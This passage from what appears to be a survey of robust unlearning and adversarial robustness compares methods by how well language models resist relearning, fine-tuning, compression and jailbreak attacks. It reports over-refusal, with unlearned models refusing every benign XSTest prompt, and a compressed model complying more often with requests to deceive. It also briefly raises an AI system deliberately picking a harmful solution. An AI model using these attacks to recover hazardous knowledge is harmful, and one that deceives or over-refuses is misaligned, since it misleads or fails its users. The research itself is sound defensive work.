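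The most careful comparison of usefulness comes from WMDP, where Choi and colleagues tuned every method until its average accuracy on hazardous questions was within half a percentage point of the others:

| Method | WMDP biology / cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% / 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | 26.2% / 26.2% | 41.4% |
| BLUR | 26.2% / 25.3% | 54.0% |
| SAUL | 26.8% / 25.1% | 54.2% |

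At equal forgetting, BLUR and SAUL were equally useful, since their MMLU scores differed by less than the variation between runs. The bi-level problem and the threshold therefore gave similar results. Sharpness-aware unlearning lost almost 13 more points, which is justified only if it makes the forgetting more durable.

SAUL's model answered only 1.5% of the reworded questions correctly, but Choi and colleagues caution that stability under small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

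### Do flatter minimisers resist relearning?

Fan and colleagues tested the durability of their unlearning method, which uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). They trained Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous biology, then let an attacker retrain it on a small number of the forgotten examples for one to three passes. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, and higher numbers mean that more knowledge has returned. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the data to forget with ordinary training on the data to keep.

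| Method | MMLU before attack | Before attack | 20 examples, 1 pass | 60 examples, 1 pass | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random noise | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
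| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Before the attack, NPO and NPO with SAM had forgotten equally well and were nearly equally useful. After the smallest attack, NPO regained 17 points and NPO with SAM regained four. This is good evidence that models with nearly the same scores can differ in durability, and that a criterion based on the neighbourhood of the weights can find a more durable one.

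The protection weakens quickly, though. The original model answers about 64% of these questions correctly, so an attacker with 60 examples regained about three quarters of the accuracy that NPO with SAM had removed. Training on 60 examples also undid more of the unlearning than three passes over 20, even though both attacks show the model the same number of examples. Counting only training steps therefore underestimates what an attacker with varied data can do.

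RMU, which retrains only a few layers, gained little from SAM. Its resistance improved when Fan and colleagues also perturbed four earlier layers during training.

SAM's benefit was smaller on MUSE. An attack on the Books model restored verbatim memory from zero to 67.5 with NPO alone and to 58.4 with NPO and SAM. Knowledge memory reached 45.3 and 38.3, respectively. On News, the differences between the two methods were only five points for verbatim memory and three for knowledge memory.

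Increasing the perturbation radius ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 further reduced verbatim memory after the attack, to 53.0, but it also reduced useful knowledge before the attack from 35.5 to 23.9. Fan and colleagues say that such a large radius prevents the model from forgetting, but their table shows that the model forgot completely at ρ = 0.1 and lost useful knowledge instead.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sharp Minima*, report larger gains on MUSE. They describe their method, StableUN, as bi-level, but its objective is a weighted sum:

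F(θ) + λ₁F̃(θ′) + λ₂R(θ′)

Here θ′ denotes the weights that one ordinary unlearning step would produce, and F̃ is the average forget loss at slightly altered versions of θ′. StableUN does not restrict its search to minimisers of a lower-level loss. When the gradients for forgetting and remembering conflict, it removes the conflicting part from the forgetting gradient. This gives priority to remembering, whereas BLUR prioritises forgetting.

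On MUSE Books, a relearning attack raised verbatim memory to 43.8 after NPO alone and to 15.2 after NPO with StableUN. Both models had shown complete forgetting before the attack, and the StableUN model scored slightly higher on utility (36.8 against 34.2). Across five base methods, StableUN reduced the average rise in verbatim memory from 41.2 to 17.5. On News, it reduced verbatim memory after the attack from 46.7 to 21.5, but knowledge memory was about the same with StableUN (50.8) as without it (50.2).

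An ablation shows how easily a damaged model can look robust. After gradient ascent, an attack with 40 examples restored 9.9 points of accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions. When Wu and colleagues added only the term F̃, the attack restored just 0.2 points, but the MMLU score had fallen from 37.5% to 25.5%, about the level of random guessing. With the full method, the attack restored 0.1 points and the MMLU score was 36.6%, almost the same as with gradient ascent alone. This comparison between the full method and gradient ascent is much more convincing, although the full method also left lower accuracy on the cybersecurity questions before the attack (24.4% against 30.1%).

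It is doubtful that flatness explains these gains. Three of StableUN's four ways of altering θ′ use a size setting of 0.0000001, far smaller than the radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used, and they saw little benefit even at 0.001. The settings are not strictly comparable, because StableUN trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. But F̃ also increases the weight on forgetting by half, which alone might make the knowledge harder to restore. A control that raised the forget weight without altering θ′ would distinguish the two explanations.

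### Smoothing the representations as well

A flat forget loss limits what small weight changes can do, but a prompt changes the model's internal representations instead. PRISM, the method of Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, tries to cover both. It works in two stages:

1. A small classifier, or probe, learns to tell harmful from harmless text by the activations at one layer of the original model. Its training includes activations altered in the worst direction within a small budget, so it keeps its answer under small shifts.
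2. With the probe frozen, the language model trains until the probe classes its activations on the unwanted text as harmless. This probe loss joins the NPO loss inside a min-max objective over small weight changes.

PRISM then removes the component of the forget gradient that is parallel to the retain gradient, so that to first order forgetting does not harm usefulness. It optimizes a min-max objective with weighted terms and does not select from a set of near-optimal models.

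Yan and colleagues attacked the MUSE Books models with 50 to 100 steps of relearning:

| Method | Useful knowledge before attack | Verbatim / knowledge memory after 50 steps | After 75 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with a retain loss | 30.3 | 3.5 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 14.3 | 17.6 / 33.8 |
| NPO with SAM | 32.8 | 3.5 / 0.0 | 8.2 / 13.3 | 15.6 / 35.4 |
| PRISM | 49.6 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 5.4 / 16.8 | 6.8 / 33.0 |

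PRISM kept far more useful knowledge and reproduced less text verbatim. It did not slow the return of factual knowledge, which was about the same for all three methods after 100 steps. In a second experiment, where the attacker had 100 examples, PRISM's knowledge memory after 100 steps was the highest of the three, at 37.5. This may be acceptable for copyright, where the exact words matter, but it would not be for hazardous knowledge.

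The ablation of PRISM fits this pattern. Removing weight smoothing raised verbatim memory after 100 steps from 6.8 to 16.7 but hardly changed knowledge memory. Removing the probe raised knowledge memory from 33.0 to 41.0. Removing the projection lowered useful knowledge before the attack from 49.6 to 32.6, so the projection accounts for much of PRISM's advantage in usefulness.

Relearning also raised the score for useful knowledge to about 60 for every method in the table, even though the attack used only text that the model was supposed to forget. Unlearning had apparently suppressed much of the lost useful knowledge rather than erasing it, and may have done the same to the unwanted knowledge.

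### Attacks through the prompt

Fan and colleagues found that flattening the loss over the weights helped against jailbreaks, even though jailbreaks don't change the weights. They attacked their WMDP models by placing automatically optimised text before each question. The attack undid a significant part of the forgetting produced by NPO alone, but none of the forgetting produced by NPO with SAM or with random noise.

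They trace this to the start of the answer. After ordinary NPO, the model's predictions for the first few tokens were still close to the original model's, so a prompt that started the answer could make the model reproduce the old knowledge. SAM changed those first predictions too. Wu and colleagues observed the same difference with StableUN and report an average improvement of 14.4% against this kind of attack.

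Yan and colleagues obtained weaker results on Llama-2-7B with three other classes of attack. The figures are the share of attempts that produced harmful output.

| Method | Conversation over several turns | Answer already begun (15 tokens) | Automatically written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.2% | 38.2% | 17.8% |
| NPO | 21.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 32.6% | 40.0% | 10.2% |
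| NPO with SAM | 24.1% | 32.5% | 0.6% |
| PRISM | 19.6% | 29.3% | 0.0% |

SAM did better than NPO with a retain loss but no better than NPO without one. PRISM had the lowest rates in this table but not in the whole experiment, although Yan and colleagues say it did. A method called DOOR had a lower rate on the conversations, 18.8%.

The same models also refused more often on XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals. The refusal rate was 88% for the original model and 100% for NPO, NPO with SAM and PRISM. A model that refuses everything resembling a sensitive question will resist many jailbreaks, so low attack success rates mean little without a limit on refusals. In the bi-level problem, the criteria for an admissible model therefore have to include ordinary helpfulness.

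### Changing only the optimiser

The methods described so far all change the objective. Lang and colleagues kept the objective, a weighted sum of forget and retain losses, and changed only the optimiser, so any difference in durability comes from the optimiser's implicit bias.

They ranked optimisers by how much information each step uses. Sophia uses estimates of curvature, Adam uses gradients, and signSGD and 1-bit Adam keep only the sign of each number in the update. At the bottom is zeroth-order optimisation, which computes no gradient. It estimates one by measuring the loss F on both sides of the current weights along random directions uᵢ:

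(1/q) Σᵢ [F(θ + μuᵢ) − F(θ − μuᵢ)] / (2μ) · uᵢ

On average, this estimate matches the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean of F over random weight changes of size μ. The method therefore optimizes the noise criterion for altered weights even though the objective doesn't explicitly include it.

On MUSE, Lang and colleagues compressed each unlearned model to four bits per weight, which often restores forgotten knowledge unintentionally. Before compression, the models trained with Sophia, Adam and the sign-based version of Adam had forgotten about equally well and were about equally useful. Afterwards, the Sophia model had recovered the largest amount of forgotten text, and the sign-based model had recovered much less.

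Lang and colleagues suggest that sign-based updates act as a filter that maps disturbed weights back onto the same discrete values, but this is doubtful because the method compresses the updates, not the weights. A simpler possibility is that sign-based updates move more weights far enough to survive rounding. Rounding undoes any change that is small compared with the spacing of the permitted values, and a sign-based step moves every weight by the same amount, including those that Adam would barely move. Earlier work that Lang and colleagues cite is consistent with this explanation, since a higher learning rate also made unlearning survive compression better.

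The sign-based optimisers only occasionally withstood 100 steps of relearning better than Adam. The zeroth-order method was consistently the hardest to reverse, but it had removed less knowledge before the attack and left the least useful model. It also seems to reach a different kind of solution. When Lang and colleagues averaged the weights of an Adam model and a sign-based model in varying proportions, every mixture behaved like its two sources. Mixtures of an Adam model and a zeroth-order model did not, which suggests that the two lie in separate low-loss regions.

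A hybrid method alternated between 20 steps of Adam and 20 zeroth-order steps, ending with the latter, to combine the advantages of both. On MUSE Books, it unlearned at least as well as Adam before any attack and resisted both compression and relearning better than SAM. On WMDP, the hybrid also beat SAM when the attacker had 40 examples, but the pure zeroth-order method did better than the hybrid when the attacker made more passes.

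Lang and colleagues alternate between two optimisers that minimise the same weighted sum, so their method has one objective and is not bi-level. They nevertheless compare the alternation to a leader-follower game, which they equate with bi-level optimisation.

### Were the models equal before the attack?

The studies used different formulations and tests, and they also differ in how well they matched the models before attacking them:

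| Study | Formulation | Test of robustness | Match before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Simple bi-level | None | – |
| Choi and colleagues | Constrained, with worst-case weight changes | Reworded questions | Similar forgetting for most methods, different usefulness |
| Fan and colleagues | Min-max forget loss plus weighted retain loss | Relearning, jailbreaks | Nearly equal on both scores |
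| Wu and colleagues | Weighted sum with a look-ahead step | Relearning, jailbreaks | Nearly equal for some base methods |
| Yan and colleagues | Min-max with gradient projection | Relearning, jailbreaks | Equal forgetting on Books, very different usefulness |
| Lang and colleagues | Weighted sum, with only the optimiser changed | Relearning, 4-bit compression | Similar for sign-based optimisers, not for zeroth-order |

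The results conflict most clearly for SAM on MUSE Books. Fan and colleagues found that SAM reduced the return of verbatim text by nine points and the return of knowledge by seven. Yan and colleagues found a difference of two points for verbatim text and a slightly worse result for knowledge.

The attacks differed in strength, which may explain some of this. After relearning, a plain NPO model scored 67.5 on verbatim memory in Fan and colleagues' experiments, 43.8 in Wu and colleagues' and 20.6 in Yan and colleagues'. These differences are larger than the improvement most defences made over the baseline. Fan and colleagues also give their attack budget as 75 to 125 examples in the text but 200 to 600 in a caption. Scores after an attack can therefore be compared only within a study.

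Even the best-matched pairs are matched only on test scores, and models with equal scores can have different losses. Suppose the original model gives a short answer with near certainty and β is 0.1. One unlearned model makes that answer e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely, and another makes it e⁵⁰ times less likely. Neither will produce the answer in a test, so both score zero. But their NPO losses are 6.3 and 0.13, compared with 13.9 before unlearning. If the second model takes longer to relearn the answer, that may simply be because the answer's probability has further to rise.

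This affects Fan and colleagues' WMDP result, where both versions of NPO were close to random guessing, and the MUSE Books results, where most methods scored exactly zero. The scores cannot show whether SAM found a flatter solution with the same loss or pushed the forgetting deeper.

A direct test of selection would stop each run at the same forget and retain losses, then subject every model to the same range of attacks. It would also repeat each run with several seeds to show how much durability varies when nobody selects for it. None of these comparisons does this. None of the methods uses resistance to relearning as an upper-level criterion over a fixed set of near-optimal models. BLUR has the right structure but selects for usefulness, while the methods designed for durability change the training objective or the optimiser.

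## What can be done when the attack is not known in advance?

Every upper-level criterion so far assumes a particular kind of attack, and a model chosen against one kind may be weak against another. Each of the three linear classifiers chosen earlier was best only against attacks measured in one norm. A developer who doesn't know what attackers will try can prepare for several attacks at once, select for a property that might carry over to new attacks, learn from data how much protection to build in, or keep several models and switch between them.

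### Preparing for several attacks at once

Suppose there are n possible attacks. Let eᵢⱼ(θ) be 1 if attack i can make the model get example j wrong, and 0 otherwise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two criteria:

average error = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢⱼ(θ)

union error = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ eᵢⱼ(θ)

If three attacks each defeat a different 20% of the examples, the average error is 20% and the union error is 60%. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) points out that the average is a suitable measure when the attacker picks an attack at random. If the attacker instead picks the most harmful attack for each input, the union error is more suitable.

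Adding an attack to the list can never lower a model's union error, so a long enough list may leave no robust model within the tolerance. Tramèr and Boneh prove that two attacks can be enough. They use the task of Tsipras and colleagues. With one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, as before, the errors are:

| Classifier | No attack | Every feature can change by 0.06 | Changes can add up to 2 | Average of the two attacks | Union of the two attacks |
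|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 5% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% | 100% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Same answer for every input | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No classifier can have an average error below 50%. The first attack can reverse the means of the weak features in an example labelled +1, and the second can reverse the strong feature in an example labelled −1. The altered examples then follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The constant classifier has the lowest union error in the table, but any reasonable tolerance would exclude it.

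Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts of the image. The conflict was milder in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where models trained against the worst attack for each image usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained and tested on a single attack.

In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained one image classifier against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then found a curved path between their weights along which the loss stays low. Models near each end of the path were best against that end's attack, and resistance to ℓ2 attacks was highest at two places in between. Zhang and Wang kept the models whose accuracy under their worst norm was within two points of the best. From these they chose the most accurate model on ordinary images and the most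 accurate under each norm. This method also selects among models within a tolerance, but the tolerance applies to robustness instead of training loss.

They then combined layers from the chosen models into one network and fine-tuned it on a weighted sum of ordinary and worst-case losses. On CIFAR-100, the network classified 58.3% of ordinary images correctly but only about 18% under all three norms, which was 2.4 points better than the stronger of two earlier methods.

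The training objective also affects which attacks a model resists. According to *RAMP* (2024), training on the worst of several attacks gives good union accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy, while training on their average does the reverse. A tolerance would directly limit the loss of ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that simple versions of both approaches can lead to unexpected trade-offs between attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), giving norm-limited attacks more weight made models more resistant to them and shifted protection away from 18 other kinds of image transformation.

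An attacker can also combine attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing two norm-limited attacks, each at reduced strength, gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. But mixing pixel changes with rotations can do more harm than either alone, so a model with low union error may still be vulnerable to the mixture.

### Selecting for a property that might transfer

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless material, such as school maths problems, can bring back knowledge that unlearning had removed. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this without knowing the fine-tuning task in advance.

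Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), starts from a general bi-level problem called invariant risk minimisation. The upper level learns an internal representation, and the lower level requires one final predictor to be optimal in several training environments at once. Wang and colleagues treat each fine-tuning task as an environment. They don't solve the bi-level problem, because differentiating through its lower level is difficult. Instead they minimise a weighted sum:

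F(θ) + γR(θ) + λ Σᵢ (slope of Aᵢ with respect to w, at w = 1)²

Here F and R are the forget and retain losses, Aᵢ is the loss on fine-tuning task i, and w is a number that multiplies the model's outputs. The last term is zero when slightly rescaling the outputs would not reduce the task's loss. It is meant to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, but it covers only one direction of change, so the loss can still slope steeply in others.

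Wang and colleagues trained ILU with a single task, GSM8K maths problems. They then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K and on five tasks it had not seen, including news classification and paraphrase detection. The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions, so lower is better. The original model scored 64%. The column for ordinary fine-tuning averages accuracy over the six tasks and over three points during each run.

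| Method | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After relearning from 60 hazardous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | – | 40% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| NPO with SAM | 44% | – | 46% |

The comparison for RMU is convincing because both versions started at 32% and had nearly the same general knowledge. The ILU model also learned the new tasks about as well as the other version (82.3% against 82.4%), so its robustness did not come from blocking fine-tuning altogether.

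Training ILU on three tasks instead of one did not help. With NPO, accuracy on hazardous questions after fine-tuning rose from 44% to 48%, and the MMLU score fell from 55.5% to 51.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that satisfying several tasks at once makes the optimisation harder.

SAM did better than ILU against deliberate relearning, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Fan and colleagues also used 60 examples and one pass, and their unprotected models ended at 63% and 64%, as in this table. But their SAM models ended at 55% and 60%, compared with 46% and 40% here.

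ILU also suppressed the exact wording of the text more completely than the facts in it. After fine-tuning on a commonsense task, the NPO model's score for verbatim memory of the MUSE news articles rose from 2.5 to 57.3, while the ILU model's stayed at zero. But the ILU model scored 48.7 on knowledge from the articles, compared with 33.1 for a model that had never seen them.

It is unclear why ILU works. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning partly reversed the weight changes that NPO made (cosine −0.41), but moved the weights almost perpendicular to the changes that ILU made (0.09). However, they also treat movement in the ordinary fine-tuning direction as a sign of recovery, and by that measure ILU did worse than NPO (0.36 against 0.16).

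A slower approach, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks throughout training. On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, TAR and ILU both held accuracy on hazardous questions to 30% after the six tasks, compared with 39% for NPO, but TAR took 124 hours to train, compared with two for ILU. Some researchers think defences trained against simulated attacks are weak against attacks that weren't simulated, while others have seen them transfer in informal tests. The TAR result doesn't settle this, because ordinary fine-tuning is a much milder test than training on hazardous text.

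### Learning how much protection to build in

A developer may know roughly what could change but not by how much. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, estimate the size of the change from validation data. They study a change in the population rather than an attacker. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a classifier for blond hair tends to rely on gender and therefore fails on blond men. Shen and colleagues divide the examples into G groups, here by hair colour and gender, and aim for good accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst.

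The lower level trains only the final layer of the network, W, to minimise

max over q of [Σ q_g L_g(W; θ, r_g) − (ν/2) Σ (q_g − 1/G)²] + (λ/2)‖W‖²

The group weights q_g add up to 1 and are larger for groups with higher losses. A larger ν keeps the weights closer to equal. L_g is the training loss of group g when the network's internal representation of each example can move by up to r_g in the most harmful direction.

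The upper level chooses ν, the radii r_g and the rest of the network (θ) to minimise the highest validation loss of any group, plus a penalty on large θ. Because these choices change the lower-level problem, this is a general bi-level problem, like hyperparameter tuning, rather than a selection from a fixed near-optimal set.

To solve it, Shen and colleagues measure how far W and q are from a lower-level solution:

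1. Hold W fixed and find the highest value of the lower-level objective over all q.
2. Hold q fixed and find its lowest value over all W.
3. Subtract the second value from the first. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a solution.

The algorithm adds this gap, multiplied by a penalty ρ, to the upper-level objective, then solves the resulting problem as a sequence of easier min-max problems. It requires the lower-level objective to be convex in W, which is why the lower level optimizes only the final layer.

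The alternative, a grid search, becomes impractical with many settings, since trying ten values for each of six settings would take a million training runs. Learning the settings has a statistical drawback too. Shen and colleagues prove a bound in which the error from tuning k settings grows roughly as √(k/n), where n is the number of validation examples in the smallest group. Using a separate radius for every group therefore requires more validation data from the smallest groups.

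In the experiments, the minority group differed between training and testing. For instance, the blond men in CelebA wore glasses only in the test images. The table shows worst-group accuracy, and also average accuracy for CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments.

| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA | CivilComments | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group weights only | 71.3% | 59.2% | 34.8% | 87.8% |
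| Group weights and radii, not bi-level | 72.7% | 72.4% | 40.8% | 88.0% |
| Bi-level, no radius | 73.9% | 77.0% | 57.9% | 79.1% |
| Bi-level, radius from a grid search | 72.3% | 82.5% | 54.7% | 80.0% |
| Bi-level, learned radius for each group | 74.2% | 82.8% | 57.4% | 78.5% |

CelebA tests an unexpected change better than the digits do, because its validation images, like its training images, had no glasses, while the digits' validation set already contained the rotation used in the test. On CelebA, the full method gained ten points over the version that was not bi-level. But learning the radii beat a grid search by only 0.3 points, far less than the variation between the three runs. On CivilComments, accuracy in the worst group rose by 17 points while average accuracy fell by more than nine. A tolerance of one to three points on average accuracy would have ruled that model out.

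A second version needs group labels for only 3% to 15% of the validation data. Its upper level also trains a model that predicts each example's group. The main training goal is for these predictions to improve performance on the worst validation group. On CelebA, this version reached 76.7% accuracy on the worst group, ten points above the best earlier method.

In both versions, the designer still decides which kinds of change to allow for and uses the data only to set the amounts. The designer cannot tell from validation images how much protection a model needs against someone who edits its weights.

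### Keeping several models and switching

Hsu and colleagues propose choosing the model after the attack appears, an approach they call reactive robustness. A developer keeps many near-optimal models and, when an attack defeats the deployed one, switches to another that withstands it. For sparse decision trees, an algorithm can list the near-optimal set, which contained about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees in their experiments. Once the attack is known, the developer can therefore solve the relaxed bi-level problem by checking every tree in the set.

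Switching models helps only if the new model disagrees with the old one on the attacked inputs. Hsu and colleagues show that two models' error rates on those inputs can differ by at most the share on which they disagree. If the old model gets 80% of the inputs wrong and the new one disagrees with it on 10%, the new one still gets at least 70% wrong.

For linear classifiers, what matters is the angle between the weight vectors. An ℓ2 attack of size η on one classifier lowers another's y(w·x) by

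η‖w‖ cos(angle between the two)

At 60 degrees the attack has half its full effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. But a moderate angle may not be enough. In the earlier problem with examples at (3, 4) and (−3, −4), the weights (0.12, 0.16) and (0, 0.25) are 37 degrees apart. An attack on the first moves (3, 4) straight towards the origin, where the two class boundaries meet, so the same size of attack defeats both classifiers. Hsu and colleagues likewise caution that diversity has to match the geometry of the attack.

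In their experiments, trees whose predictions differed more from those of the attacked tree tended to do better on the attacked examples, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of six datasets. Switching models helped less for ten image classifiers that shared most of their network. These classified 97.3% of ordinary animal photographs correctly. An attack reduced the targeted model's accuracy to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same altered images, so switching to one of them recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on average.

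A persistent attacker can also attack the replacement. When Hsu and colleagues attacked trees individually on three datasets, changing one yes-or-no feature per example cut accuracy by at least 60% for all but one tree. When they attacked several trees together, the attack became weaker against each tree as the number of targets increased to ten. But finding these attacks required an exhaustive search on sets of only 100 examples, and they do not claim protection against every adaptive attack.

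The developer could also take a majority vote among many models. Suppose an attack fools each of 101 models 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, a bound from Hsu and colleagues implies that the attack fools the majority less than 0.02% of the time. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the bound rises to 73%, which guarantees almost nothing. An attacker who targets the vote will look for changes that fool many models at once.

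The drawback of using diverse models is that together they reveal more about the training data than a single sparse tree, which reveals little. Suppose the near-optimal models' predicted probabilities for some input are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. One model's estimate then has a typical error of 0.2, while the average of 100 models drawn from a very large set has a typical error of 0.02.

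Hsu and colleagues tested this with an attack that reconstructs training examples from up to 200 trees. It recovered the data more accurately from a diverse selection of trees than from trees similar to the best one. The leaked information is mainly about the data as a whole. Changing K of the n training examples leaves every near-optimal model within a tolerance of ε + 2K/n, so the complete set of near-optimal models looks almost the same whether or not the training data include a particular person. A developer can reduce the leak by keeping the spare models private, but each switch to a spare model exposes that model.

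### Uneven transfer under compression

Selecting for a general property assumes that a model that is stable in one respect will be stable in others. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested this for rounding, which changes the weights without any attacker. They compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, with three compressed versions. The largest changes were mostly in the one labelled INT4, which has four bits per weight:

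| Test | 16-bit | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 71.6% | 67.3% |
| Following explicit instructions | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Answering ordinary users' requests | 66.0% | 57.7% |
| Complying with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Complying with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 19.0% |

After compression, the model was more likely to deceive, but a developer who checked only truthfulness and instruction-following would conclude that compression had done no harm. With 300 prompts per test, the standard error of the difference in deception is about four points if the two samples are independent, so the 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 4.3-point rise for unsafe requests could be due to chance.

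The multiple-choice tests gave no clear evidence that safety changed differently from general ability. The difference appeared only when the models wrote their own answers. In a smaller Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78% at INT4. But 42% of its answers had become repetitive and incoherent, so part of the apparent loss of safety may have been a general breakdown.

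Protection sometimes transfers to attacks that the defence was not designed for. For example, sharpness-aware unlearning helped against some jailbreaks, although it considers only changes to the weights. But a developer cannot infer from the criterion whether protection will transfer, and has to test each combination of defence and attack.

### Testing with attacks that selection did not use

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and Boneh show why testing needs such attacks. They trained an MNIST classifier against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. The classifier appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that do not use gradients. Training had made the gradient a poor guide to harmful ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, a problem called gradient masking. A gradient attack with more steps could also have missed this weakness.

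The right adaptive attack depends on the defence. Against a model with flat minima, it should use larger steps. Against SpecDef, it should first split the layers to undo the added curvature. Against a system that switches models, it should target several models at once, and against ILU it should fine-tune on the removed knowledge itself.

A model's score on the criterion used to select it is too optimistic for two reasons, one of which is chance. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 40% under attack, and a developer tests each on 500 examples. The standard error of each score is 2.2 points, so if the measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be about 45%. Testing the chosen model on fresh examples removes this bias.

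Fresh examples do not remove the error that comes from the attack. Selection favours robust models, but also models on which this particular attack happens to work badly. Suppose true robustness and the amount that the attack misses vary independently between models, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three points. The highest-scoring of 50 models will then score about 9.5 points above average, but only half of that lead will come from true robustness.

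*Auto-ART* (2026) measured this overstatement on ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Their accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm.

Developers should reserve some kinds of attack for the final test, just as they reserve some examples. If they change the model because of the result, those attacks have influenced the choice of model, and they need new ones for the next test.

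## What changes when the designer does not control which solution is chosen?

The simple bi-level problem assumes that the developer can pick any near-optimal model. But many developers set only the training data or the hyperparameters, and the training algorithm determines which near-optimal model they get. This lack of control is worse if an AI system with aims of its own searches for the solution, because it may deliberately pick a harmful one that scores well.

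### Optimistic and pessimistic formulations

Write h for the settings that the developer controls and S(h) for the set of weights θ that minimise the training loss under those settings. The models in S(h) may differ in the robustness criterion U, so the developer has to decide which value of U to plan for. The optimistic formulation plans for the best model in the set:

minimise over h: min over θ ∈ S(h) of U(θ)

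The pessimistic formulation plans for the worst:

minimise over h: max over θ ∈ S(h) of U(θ)

Suppose U is the error rate under attack, and training can end at either of two models under each setting:

| Setting | More robust model | Less robust model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% |
| B | 25% | 30% |

Under the optimistic formulation, the designer chooses A, because 10% is the lowest error rate in the table. Under the pessimistic formulation, the designer chooses B, because its worst model has an error rate of 30%, compared with 60% for A's worst model. Neither formulation accounts for how often training ends at each model. If training under B ends at its two models equally often, B's average error is 27.5%, and A's average is lower only if training under A ends at its robust model more than 65% of the time.

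When the developer picks the model, a larger tolerance ε can improve robustness but never reduce it, because it adds candidates. In the pessimistic problem, training might return any of those added models, so the guaranteed value of U can only stay the same or get worse. Suppose a small tolerance adds two models to setting B, with error rates of 5% and 50%. A developer who can choose among the models can lower the error rate from 25% to 5%, but the pessimistic value rises from 30% to 50%.

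The worst case can even be infinite. The exact minimisers of the two-weight model include (1,000, 0.001) and points further along the curve. A small weight change of fixed size can raise the loss more at points further along the curve, with no upper limit. A pessimistic developer would therefore have to restrict the size of the weights.

### Which solution the algorithm returns

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) argues that neither formulation describes what common algorithms do. These algorithms alternate between training the model and adjusting the settings. After each adjustment, they either retrain the model from the same initial weights (a cold start) or continue from the current weights (a warm start), which takes much less computation.

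Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and fitting the first dataset requires only that θ₁ = 1. After training on it, the developer replaces it with a dataset that requires only that θ₂ = 1. If training restarts from zero (a cold start), gradient descent ends at (0, 1). If training continues from the earlier solution (a warm start), it ends at (1, 1), because nothing in the new data changes θ₁. Both models fit the new data exactly, but the warm-started model also fits the dataset that was replaced.

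Vicol and colleagues found that this memory can be very large. Their first task was dataset distillation, which replaces a dataset with a few artificial examples. The algorithm had to learn a single image, with a label that could mix all ten classes, so that a linear classifier trained on it would do well on 10,000 MNIST digits. In a second task, it learned to transform 50 training images so that the resulting classifier would do well on validation data. The table shows accuracy on the original or validation data.

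| Method | One learned image: MNIST / CIFAR-10 | Learned transformation: MNIST / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% / 17.6% | 84.9% / 45.4% |
| Warm start | 90.8% / 50.3% | 92.8% / 59.3% |
| Retrained from scratch with the final warm-start settings | 12.9% / 10.2% | 9.2% / 11.1% |

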